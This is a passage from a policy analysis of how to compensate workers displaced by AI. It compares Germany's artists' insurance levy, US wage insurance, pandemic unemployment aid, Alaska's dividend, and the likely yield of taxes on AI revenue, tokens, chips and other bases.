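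Members earn €21,016 a year on average, according to a statement Mangold submitted to the parliament. Contributions are roughly 40% of income, or about €8,400 for an average member. The member pays €4,200 of that, the levy on firms covers €2,520 and the government adds €1,680.

The levy is 4.9% of fees in 2026, and the draft *Künstlersozialabgabe-Verordnung 2027* (Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales, 2026) would raise it to 5.0% for 2027. Firms owe it on the fees they pay to all self-employed artists and writers, including those who are not KSK members. If they owed it only on members' fees, they could save money by hiring non-members. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted this reasoning in 1987. A fund for displaced freelancers would face the same risk if it charged clients only for hiring the people it protects.

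Auditors from the public pension insurer check whether firms have reported their fees and collect what they still owe, according to a leaflet from the IHK, the German chambers of commerce. VIBSS, an advice service for sports clubs, says auditors can claim arrears for four years and that small employers may instead confirm in writing that they know their duties. Germany expanded these audits in 2015. The levy rate fell from 5.2% in 2016 to 4.2% in 2018, which the government attributed largely to more firms paying. The auditors were already visiting employers to check payroll contributions, so the extra checks were relatively cheap.

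Membership is easier to verify than the cause of a loss, but the membership rules leave some people out. Literary translators qualify for the KSK, while someone who translates only technical manuals probably does not. In 2020 Bavaria announced pandemic aid of €1,000 a month for KSK members, then opened it to other artists after complaints that many did not belong to the KSK. Members who were still paid for concerts held online could also have qualified, unless the state checked their income.

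The KSK insures members against old age and illness, but not against losing clients. A member who earns less pays lower contributions but receives no cash, and her future pension grows more slowly. If she earns too little in more than two years out of six, she can lose her membership. A fund that paid current KSK members could therefore miss the people who had lost the most.

### When the levy disappears with the work

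Firms owe the levy only when they pay for work by a natural person, according to vbw (2024), a Bavarian business association. A publisher that pays illustrators €10,000 a year owes €490 at the 2026 rate. If it replaces half of that work with AI-generated pictures, it owes €245, and if it replaces all of it, it owes nothing. An illustrator who uses AI and invoices the publisher probably still triggers the levy, but the publisher's own subscription to an image generator doesn't.

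The KSK needs €430 million from the levy in 2027 and expects firms to pay €7.28 billion in fees, according to the Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales' *Berechnung des Künstlersozialabgabesatzes 2027* (2026). That requires a 5.9% rate, which a surplus from earlier years reduces to 5.0%. If fees fell by another 20% and the KSK's costs stayed the same, the rate before any surplus would rise to 7.4%. The real increase would be smaller, because members who earn less also need lower contributions, but each rise makes human work more expensive compared with AI.

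BDKV (2026), which represents concert promoters, describes a similar spiral in which higher costs lead to fewer productions, less money for the KSK and then more pressure on costs. AI may not be the reason for the current weakness. Early reports of fees for 2025 were 5.35% lower than those for 2024, but the ministry gives no cause. In its *Stellungnahme zur Künstlersozialabgabe-Verordnung 2027*, the visual artists' association BBK mentions cuts to public arts budgets and questions why the ministry expects fees to grow again.

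Artists want more companies to pay the levy. Germany's governing parties have agreed that it must cover the increasingly digital use of artistic works. In *Ausweitung der Künstlersozialabgabe auf digitale Plattformen* (2026), an entry in the parliament's lobbying register, Pro Musik asks the government to do this by charging commercial platforms, and the BBK asks for the same. Neither request mentions AI. Companies based abroad currently owe nothing, even for a performance in Germany. Ringleb and Voges, writing as chairs of the KSK's advisory board, asked the government to raise its share to 25% until foreign companies pay.

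In November, the German government proposed that AI providers pay when their systems generate content in the EU that competes with human work, wherever they trained the models (Cornelißen, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*). The money would go through collecting societies rather than the KSK, and only rightsholders who let providers train on their works free of charge would receive it. Others would have to negotiate their own licences. In the second quarter of 2027, the European Commission plans to present a package of laws that also covers copyright, but it has not committed to this idea.

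Katharina de la Durantaye, a Berlin law professor, had also suggested a levy on generative AI, with collecting societies distributing the money (de la Durantaye (2026), in *Stellungnahme für das öffentliche Fachgespräch des Ausschusses für Kultur und Medien*). Under either proposal, a KSK member who had sold all her rights might receive nothing.

Sending the money to the KSK instead would raise a constitutional problem. The Constitutional Court accepted the existing levy because artists and the firms that market their work depend on each other, somewhat as employees and employers do. An AI company that competes with illustrators has no such relationship with them, though a company that trained its AI on their pictures might come closer to having one. The government could avoid this problem by collecting an ordinary tax and increasing its own contribution to the KSK, but parliament would then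 decide each year how much of the money to pass on.

### A fall in earnings

Wage insurance pays people part of the income they lose when they move to a worse-paid job. TAA included a version for workers aged 50 and over. Under its latest rules, a worker whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year could receive half of the fall in pay for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. Somebody who went from $40,000 to $30,000 would get $5,000 a year. These workers first had to pass the import test, but a country could offer wage insurance without that test and ask only for the old and new payslips.

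*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) measured the effect of wage insurance by comparing workers who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with workers who were just under. Those eligible for the insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. They also earned about $18,000 more over four years, mainly because they returned to work sooner. The government made a net gain too, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), because it paid less in unemployment benefits and received more in taxes.

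The size of the gain is uncertain. Workers whose TAA petitions had failed could not get wage insurance, so turning 50 should not have affected their total earnings. But a chart in NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* shows an estimated difference of about minus $14,000 after four years. Only a few thousand people used the insurance in most years.

Wage insurance is also hard to apply to freelancers, who may never start a new job. They lose clients gradually and replace some of them, so there is no single date from which to count two years.

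Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which Congress created in March 2020, covered freelancers and gig workers. At first, applicants only had to declare that they had lost work because of the pandemic. States paid at least half their average unemployment benefit, with more for people who could document higher earnings, and the federal government added $600 a week until the end of July. By summer, states were reporting more than ten million continuing claims, although duplicates and fraud inflated the figure.

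The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2023 that fraudsters had taken between $100 billion and $135 billion from all the pandemic unemployment programmes, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid. For Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, one of those programmes, the Department of Labor put improper payments at 35.9% of the money paid out. Improper payments include honest mistakes and payments that officials could not verify, as well as fraud.

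Much of the fraud involved stolen identities, and criminal groups abroad filed some of the claims. Better identity checks could prevent many fraudulent claims without requiring applicants to explain why their income fell. A real freelancer's losses are harder to check because no employer can confirm them. From the end of 2020, new applicants had to provide evidence that they had been working, which reduced payments to people who had not been working but made it harder for people with poor records to claim.

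Harmed people missed out on money even while fraudsters collected it. A musician who had earned $40,000 from concerts and $6,000 from a part-time shop job usually had to claim ordinary unemployment insurance, which counted only her shop wages. Congress later offered people in this position an extra $100 a week, but only in states that agreed to take part.

### What a freelancer would have earned

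A fund that pays for lost income needs a baseline, the income it treats as normal. Freelancers' income varies so much that the choice of baseline year can decide the claim. Suppose a translator earned the following amounts in earlier years and makes €18,000 in 2026.

| Baseline | Normal income | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €38,000 | 53% |
| 2024 | €22,000 | 18% |
| 2025 | €30,000 | 40% |
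| Average of the three years | €30,000 | 40% |

If the fund requires a one-third loss of income, the claimant qualifies unless the fund measures her loss against 2024. A three-year average reduces the effect of one good or bad year, but it adjusts slowly when a business is growing, and a new freelancer doesn't have three years of income to average.

A test that compares income only with the previous year's can also miss a steady decline. If a designer earning €30,000 loses 15% of her income every year, she earns about €18,400 after three years. She has lost 39% in total, but never a third in a single year. A fixed baseline would catch this, though after ten years it would be a poor guide to what she might have earned without AI.

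Freelancers can also choose when to send invoices. A translator with a baseline of €30,000 who has earned €21,000 by December is €1,000 over the limit. If she delays a €2,000 invoice until January, she reports €19,000 and qualifies. Paying a share of any loss, with no minimum, removes the jump in payment at the limit. But if the fund covers half of the loss, each €100 she hides or postpones still raises her payment by €50, and each extra €100 she earns lowers it by €50. Earlier tax returns help prevent her from exaggerating the baseline, since she filed them before she knew they would affect her compensation.

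Earnings can also fall for reasons other than AI. A translator who takes a year off for a baby meets a test based on lost earnings as easily as one who loses her clients to a chatbot. Paying the translator on leave is an error only if the fund is supposed to cover losses from automation alone.

### Paying everyone

Alaska has paid an annual dividend to nearly all its residents since 1982. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income. Applicants must have lived in Alaska for the whole previous year and intend to stay, but they do not have to prove need or loss. More than 600,000 people normally receive the dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025.

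Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested whether Alaska's dividend discourages work. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed its employment closely before the payments began in 1982. The share of Alaskans with a job did not fall, while the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people work less but that others find jobs because Alaskans spend the dividend at local businesses. This is good evidence about a small yearly payment, but people might respond differently to one large enough to live on.

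A dividend reaches almost everyone who lives in the state. But if AI displaced 1% of the recipients, they would receive $6 million of a $600 million payout, and the rest would go to people it had not displaced. Supporters of a dividend can answer that residents own the oil, so they all deserve a share. Sanders justifies public ownership of AI companies the same way. That argument is a reason to share the gains from AI, but not a way to compensate particular people for their losses.

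The payment is also less secure than its simple rules suggest. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut it by about half to help close a budget deficit, and since then politicians have argued over the amount almost every year. A government could cut a dividend from AI revenue in the same way.

### One translator under four tests

The translator with the varying income normally earns €30,000 a year and now earns €18,000, a loss of €12,000, or 40%. The table applies the real schemes' rules to her, assuming that she lives in the right country, that she is old enough, and that a dollar equals a euro. The last column shows what happens to a designer in Dhaka who has lost 40% of her income from foreign clients.

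| Test | Scheme | The translator | The designer in Dhaka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | TAA | Nothing | Excluded |
| Occupation | KSK | No cash | Excluded |
| Earnings | Wage insurance | Up to €5,000 a year for two years | Excluded |
| Everyone | Alaska's dividend | €1,000 a year | Excluded |

TAA would reject the translator because she is self-employed, even if it were still accepting petitions. If Congress extended it to freelancers and to work lost to automation, she would still have to find other translators who had lost the same clients and hope that those clients answered an investigator's questions.

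A literary translator can belong to the KSK, Germany's social insurance fund for artists and writers, but her support shrinks as her income falls. The levy and government funding cover about €6,000 of her insurance if she earns €30,000, and about €3,600 if she earns €18,000. To compensate her, the KSK would have to pay more when she earns less, which would require a new source of money and an earnings test.

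Wage insurance would pay half of her loss, or €6,000 a year, but the limit reduces that to €5,000. This covers 42% of her loss, by far the best result of the four. The payment depends on a generous reading of the rules, since she has not taken a new job. If the fund used 2024 as the baseline, she would get only €2,000 a year. Under Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, she might have received nothing. Unemployment benefits usually replace about half of past earnings and shrink as a claimant earns more, so a person who still makes 60% of her old income often earns too much to qualify.

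The dividend is the easiest payment to get, but it covers only 8% of her loss.

The designer in Dhaka fails all four tests because of where she lives and works. TAA, which included wage insurance, covered jobs in the United States. Alaska pays only its own residents. The KSK's rules are the most awkward for her, because the levy also applies to fees for artists abroad, but she can't join unless she works mainly in Germany. A German firm that buys €1,000 of logos from her owes the KSK €49, which helps to insure German designers who compete with her.

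An earnings test would be the easiest to extend to a freelancer in Bangladesh. A fund could calculate her baseline from a freelance platform's records without asking Bangladesh for tax records. Those records would miss work she had done outside the platform, and if she moved clients elsewhere, she would appear to have lost them. If she lost $400 a year and the fund replaced half, it would have to pay for an identity check and an international transfer out of the $200. A government that taxed AI companies for this purpose would also have to persuade its voters to send the money abroad.

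## How much each scheme could pay if displacement became broad

A 3% tax on the generative AI industry's sales would raise about $6 billion a year at the industry's current size. That would probably be enough to compensate one occupation, such as American translators, for what AI has cost them. But if AI displaced five million people who had each earned $40,000 a year, each would get $1,200 a year, or 3% of their lost earnings.

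### Three sizes of loss

There is no reliable count of self-employed people who have lost work to AI, so the headcounts and losses in these three American cases are assumptions.

| Case | People | Yearly loss each | Total loss | Charge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One occupation (translators) | 50,000 | $12,000 | $600 million | $1.2 billion |
| All exposed freelancers | 2 million | $6,000 | $12 billion | $24 billion |
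| Broad displacement | 5 million | $40,000 | $200 billion | $400 billion |

The charge is twice the loss because some of the money would not reach the people harmed. Large music societies spend about a tenth of their money on administration, and 35.9% of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance went out in improper payments. A fund with the same costs and errors that collected 90% of what companies owed it (an assumption) would deliver 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.64, or about 52%, of the charge to people who had been harmed. That estimate is not unusually pessimistic, since French authors and performers receive at most 46% of the levy on a phone.

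The freelancers' total depends heavily on the average loss. A translator on the platform that Qiao and colleagues studied would lose about $400 a year if her income there fell by 30%. If that were typical, two million freelancers would lose $800 million, not $12 billion. The higher figure rests on the assumption that many of them made their living from this work.

Nothing on the scale of the third case has happened yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that effects on the labour market so far appear small and mixed. According to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, Goldman Sachs researchers expect unemployment to rise by half a percentage point, or about 850,000 Americans, while Dario Amodei predicts that it could reach 20% within five years, or 34 million.

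Five million is within the range economists use to plan for AI. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines one scenario with 2% fewer workers, or about three million people at any time, and another with 6% fewer, or about ten million, without assigning a probability to either. For comparison, it cites an estimate that competition from China eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026) gives an estimate that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work, though some displaced workers would find other work.

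### The arithmetic of a 3% tax

OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). At the House bill's starting rate of 3% of revenue, the company would owe $1.5 billion. Divided among five million people, that is $300 each, or about two days' pay for someone who earned $40,000 a year. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors would also have given each of the five million people $300, but only once.

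Annualised revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year, so it can differ from what a company would report on a tax return. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports quarterly revenue equivalent to $40 billion a year. On that basis, the tax would raise $1.2 billion, or $240 each.

*An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the research firm Exponential View estimated the whole generative AI industry's revenue at close to $200 billion a year in August. That is about the same as the total loss in the third case, so the share of the loss that the tax could cover, before leakage, is about equal to the tax rate.

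| Tax rate | OpenAI alone, per person | Whole industry, per person | Whole industry, after leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $300 | $1,200 | $600 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| 20% | $2,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 100% | $10,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |

The higher rates are unrealistic because customers would buy less. Exponential View's research, summarised in *The State of the AI Economy*, found that usage rises by 12 to 18% for every 10% fall in the price of tokens. If customers reacted as strongly to a price rise and bore the whole tax, a 12% tax would reduce usage by 11 to 16% and raise $20–21 billion instead of $24 billion. If they reacted that way at every price, the most a tax could raise at any rate would be about $150 billion a year with the weaker reaction and about $70 billion with the stronger one. These limits assume the estimate holds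 far beyond the prices people have actually paid, but they suggest that no tax on AI revenue could cover a $200 billion loss while the industry is this size.

Ordinary unemployment insurance would pay more than most of these taxes could fund. It generally replaces about half of a worker's wage for 26 weeks, or $10,000 for someone who earned $40,000. If all five million workers qualified for that amount, it would cost $50 billion. Dynan and colleagues point out that officials would not have to find out why anyone had lost a job. They also note that the programme leaves out gig workers, and that people whose occupation has collapsed may need longer than six months to find another.

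### Which sales to count

The tax base can change a lot depending on how AI revenue is defined. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud company, OpenAI counts only its own share as revenue, while Anthropic counts the full price. In a hypothetical sale where the customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, a 3% tax on reported revenue would be $2.40 for OpenAI and $3 for Anthropic.

A tax could also count the same money several times. In an example from The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a customer pays $100 for a coding application, the application's maker pays about $60 of that to an AI developer, and about $30 goes on to a cloud company. Those sales add up to about $190, so a 3% tax at every stage would collect about $5.70. Exponential View's $200 billion excludes this double counting. Taxing every stage would raise more for the fund, but it would favour companies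 that do everything themselves, since they have no sales between stages to tax.

Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* shows that estimates of AI revenue or spending in 2025 run from $37 billion, for American businesses' purchases of generative AI, to $1.478 trillion, for all AI spending worldwide. A 3% tax on the first figure would give each of the five million $222, and the same tax on the second would give each about $8,870. The $1.4 trillion forecast that Michel uses is near the top of this range, which is why 3% of it comes to $42 billion rather than $6 billion.

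The $6 billion also assumes that the United States can tax the industry's sales everywhere. If it could tax only sales to Americans, and those were half of the total, every payment would halve. A country without large AI companies would be in an even weaker position. *Taxing times*, by the British think tank IPPR, suggests a token tax for Britain but doesn't estimate what it would raise. If Britain bought 3.5% of the world's AI, roughly its share of the world economy, a 3% tax would raise $210 million. If displacement were on the same scale as in the American case, about a million Britons would have lost their incomes, and each would get $210.

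### The rate each base would have to bear

The next table shows how high each charge would have to be to compensate everyone in full after leakage. It converts euros to dollars one for one and assumes nobody changes what they buy.

| Charge base | Translators | Exposed freelancers | Five million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | 0.6% | 12% | 200% |
| Value of tokens | 0.5% | 10% | 163% |
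| AI chips | 0.3% | 6% | 100% |
| Data-centre electricity, per kilowatt-hour | 0.7 cents | 14 cents | $2.27 |
| Copying devices, per large phone | $12 | $241 | $4,017 |
| Fees to artists and writers | 4% | 81% | 1,357% |
| Household spending | 0.006% | 0.12% | 2% |

A levy on almost any base could raise enough to support translators if they were the only group compensated. A $12 levy on each phone would be lower than France's, and a 4% levy on fees paid to artists and writers would be lower than Germany's. But the revenue from the French and German levies is already promised to other people, so a translators' fund would need an additional levy.

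Compensating all exposed freelancers would require a much wider tax base than their own fees. An 81% tax on those fees would make clients stop hiring the people the fund was meant to help. A 12% tax on AI revenue is higher than any rate in the American bills, but lower than the value-added tax Europeans pay on most purchases. Only household spending is a large enough base to compensate five million workers. Americans spend roughly $20 trillion a year, so a 1% tax on all of it would raise $200 billion.

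### Bases that grow and bases that don't

A larger tax base increases the payment per person only if it grows faster than the number of people harmed. If AI revenue tripled to $600 billion, a 3% tax would raise $18 billion, or $3,600 for each of five million displaced people. If the number displaced also tripled, to 15 million, each would still get $1,200.

Displacement itself may add little to AI revenue. Firms that cut their spending on freelance platforms spent 3 to 30 cents more on AI for each dollar they saved. If employers replaced workers at the same ratio, AI companies would receive $1,200 to $12,000 for each $40,000 income lost, and a 3% tax on that would add $36 to $360 to the fund. These amounts are probably too low, since the firms' records don't cover all of their AI spending.

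Device sales have no link to displacement. An agency that replaces ten translators doesn't buy more phones, and it may need fewer computers. Fees paid to people fall as displacement grows, so Germany's levy on artists' fees and a charge on human-driven rides would both raise less money just as more people needed help.

Revenue from a charge on robotaxi rides would follow displacement most closely. Suppose each robotaxi ride replaces one that would have earned a human driver $12. A driver who loses 2,000 fares a year loses $24,000, and a charge of $1 a ride raises $2,000 for her. The fund can cover a twelfth of the loss whether robotaxis have replaced a thousand drivers or a million. It would cover a larger share if low robotaxi fares led people to take extra rides, because those rides would add revenue without taking a fare from any driver.

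Chip purchases come before displacement, so a government could tax them now and save the money for people who lose work later. In the first quarter of 2026, customers paid about $30 billion for generative AI, while about $100 billion was spent building up the supply of chips, according to DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*. At that pace, a 3% tax on the chip spending would raise $12 billion a year, twice as much as the tax on revenue. If the government waited until displacement was obvious, much of that spending might be over.

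Compute use could grow much faster than the number of users because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use about 1,200 times as much compute as chat, according to Exponential View's research. Agents are also more likely than chatbots to take over whole jobs. But the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that the base of a tax on training compute shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

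AI revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. For a 3% tax to raise $200 billion, the industry would need revenue of $6.7 trillion, which it would reach in a little over three years if its revenue tripled every year. You and Bye note that a few more years of such growth would make the industry as large as today's world economy, which they don't consider a reasonable forecast. OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November. An industry with $6.7 trillion in revenue would also probably have displaced far more than five million people.

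### Falling token prices

Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, even though the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023. Companies responded to cheaper tokens by running more AI agents. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

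The outcome depends on how much usage grows when prices fall. If the price falls by 10%, usage has to rise by 11.1% to keep revenue level. Exponential View's lowest estimate of that rise is 12%, barely enough. In September, Fortune (2026) reported data from the payments company Ramp showing that the price American businesses pay for a million tokens had fallen 41% since March, from $1.15 to 68 cents. On Exponential View's estimates, a fall of that size would increase spending by between 4% and 35%.

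The top 1% of business customers by spending, who account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Businesses also moved to cheaper models, and the most advanced models fell from 53% of their usage in early August to 45% by September. If a cheaper model does the same job, the fund collects less even though the displaced worker loses just as much.

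These figures show a much slower decline than the 200-fold yearly fall that The AI Daily Brief reports. That number probably refers to the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, while Ramp measures what customers pay for the models they choose, and many keep buying newer ones. Ramp's measure is the relevant one for a tax on sales, which is charged on the price customers actually pay.

Token volumes give a rough check on the revenue estimates. Exponential View estimates that the world uses more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month. At 68 cents per million, those tokens are worth about $20 billion a month, or $245 billion a year. This total is higher than the industry's revenue, perhaps because some tokens are free and American businesses may pay more than the average. At 2%, the House bill's starting rate for tokens, a tax on this total would raise $4.9 billion a year.

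A fixed charge of 10 cents per million tokens would raise $36 billion a year, or $7,200 for each of the five million, if usage stayed the same. Falling prices wouldn't reduce that revenue, but the charge is 15% of the current price and would become a larger share as tokens got cheaper.

### The charges side by side

The AI revenue, token and chip figures in the table below come from industry estimates. The electricity tax figure is Salinas's estimate of what her tax would raise. The device levy figure is based on what France collected per inhabitant in 2018, and the fee levy figure on what German firms should owe in 2027, both scaled up to 340 million Americans. The million robotaxi rides a week, the 3% rate on chips and the 1% rate on household spending are assumptions. All payments are shown before leakage, which would leave roughly half for the people the fund was meant for.

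| Charge | Possible yield a year | As displacement grows | Payment to each of five million | The result depends most on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-style levy on devices | $1.4 billion | Hardly changes | $280 | How many devices the levy covers |
| German-style levy on fees, 5% | $1.5 billion | Shrinks | $295 | Clients still hiring people |
| $1 per robotaxi ride | $52 million | Grows in step | $10 | The number of rides |
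| Data-centre electricity, 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $1.76 billion | Grows, less so with efficient chips | $352 | Where companies build |
| AI chips, 3% | $12 billion | Grows early, may then fall | $2,400 | How long the building boom lasts |
| Value of tokens, 2% | $4.9 billion | Grows if usage outpaces price cuts | $980 | How the law values a token |
| AI revenue, 3% | $6 billion | Grows if usage outpaces price cuts | $1,200 | What counts as AI revenue |
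| Licence fee, 5–7% of AI revenue | $10–14 billion | Same as AI revenue | $2,000–2,800 | Whether it can go to people without copyrights |
| Half of AI companies' shares | $25 billion per $1 trillion of company value | Grows with share prices | $5,000 per $1 trillion | Whether the companies pay dividends |
| Household spending, 1% | $200 billion | Falls if lost wages reduce spending | $40,000 | Whether voters accept it |

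The last column matters more for some rows than others. Voss's suggested licence fee would go to rightsholders, so most displaced workers would get nothing from it. Sanders' bill would use the shares to finance payments to all Americans. A $25 billion payout split among 340 million people instead of five million would give each person $74.

Sectoral bargaining has no row because it can raise money only from the industry that signs the agreement. The amount it could pay depends on how much the companies still need their workers, and in the third case they would need fewer every year.

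### The treasury's own losses

The treasury would lose money too. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that labour income is taxed at 25.5% to 33.5%. At those rates, if five million people lost $200 billion in wages, the government would lose $51–67 billion a year, at least eight times what a 3% tax on AI revenue would raise. Wenger puts taxes on labour at two-thirds of federal revenue. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) gives a figure of 84%, but that includes all individual income tax, some of which is tax on investments.

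Some of the lost revenue would return through taxes on profits. If the whole $200 billion became corporate profit, the 21% corporate tax would bring in up to $42 billion. In practice companies pay less than 21%, and Price and Suresh calculate that the corporate rate would have to roughly double to match the tax on labour. If competition instead drove the price of AI down to its cost, there might be little extra profit to tax, although customers would gain from lower prices. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports modelling by Yale's Budget Lab which finds that an AI boom would improve the federal budget less than earlier surges in growth did, because more of the income would go to capital.

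A rich country could still afford to compensate five million people. The $200 billion they would lose is about 0.7% of a $30 trillion economy. In the scenarios of Dynan and colleagues with moderately faster productivity growth, output is about 5% higher after ten years, or $1.5 trillion a year in an economy of that size. Most of this gain would not appear in AI companies' sales. If a manufacturer pays $100 for an AI translation of a manual and saves $1,900, AI revenue rises by only $100, and the $1,900 goes to the manufacturer's owners or customers.

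Taxes on profits, capital gains or spending could reach the other $1,900. According to Leddy, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings want lawmakers to revise capital taxes broadly because they expect a specific tax on AI to do far less than its supporters hope. Even closing existing tax breaks could raise more than a 3% tax on AI would. Ramzanali cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, or $15,000 for each of the five million. Congress could not recover all of that every year, since some of the breaks only delay tax.
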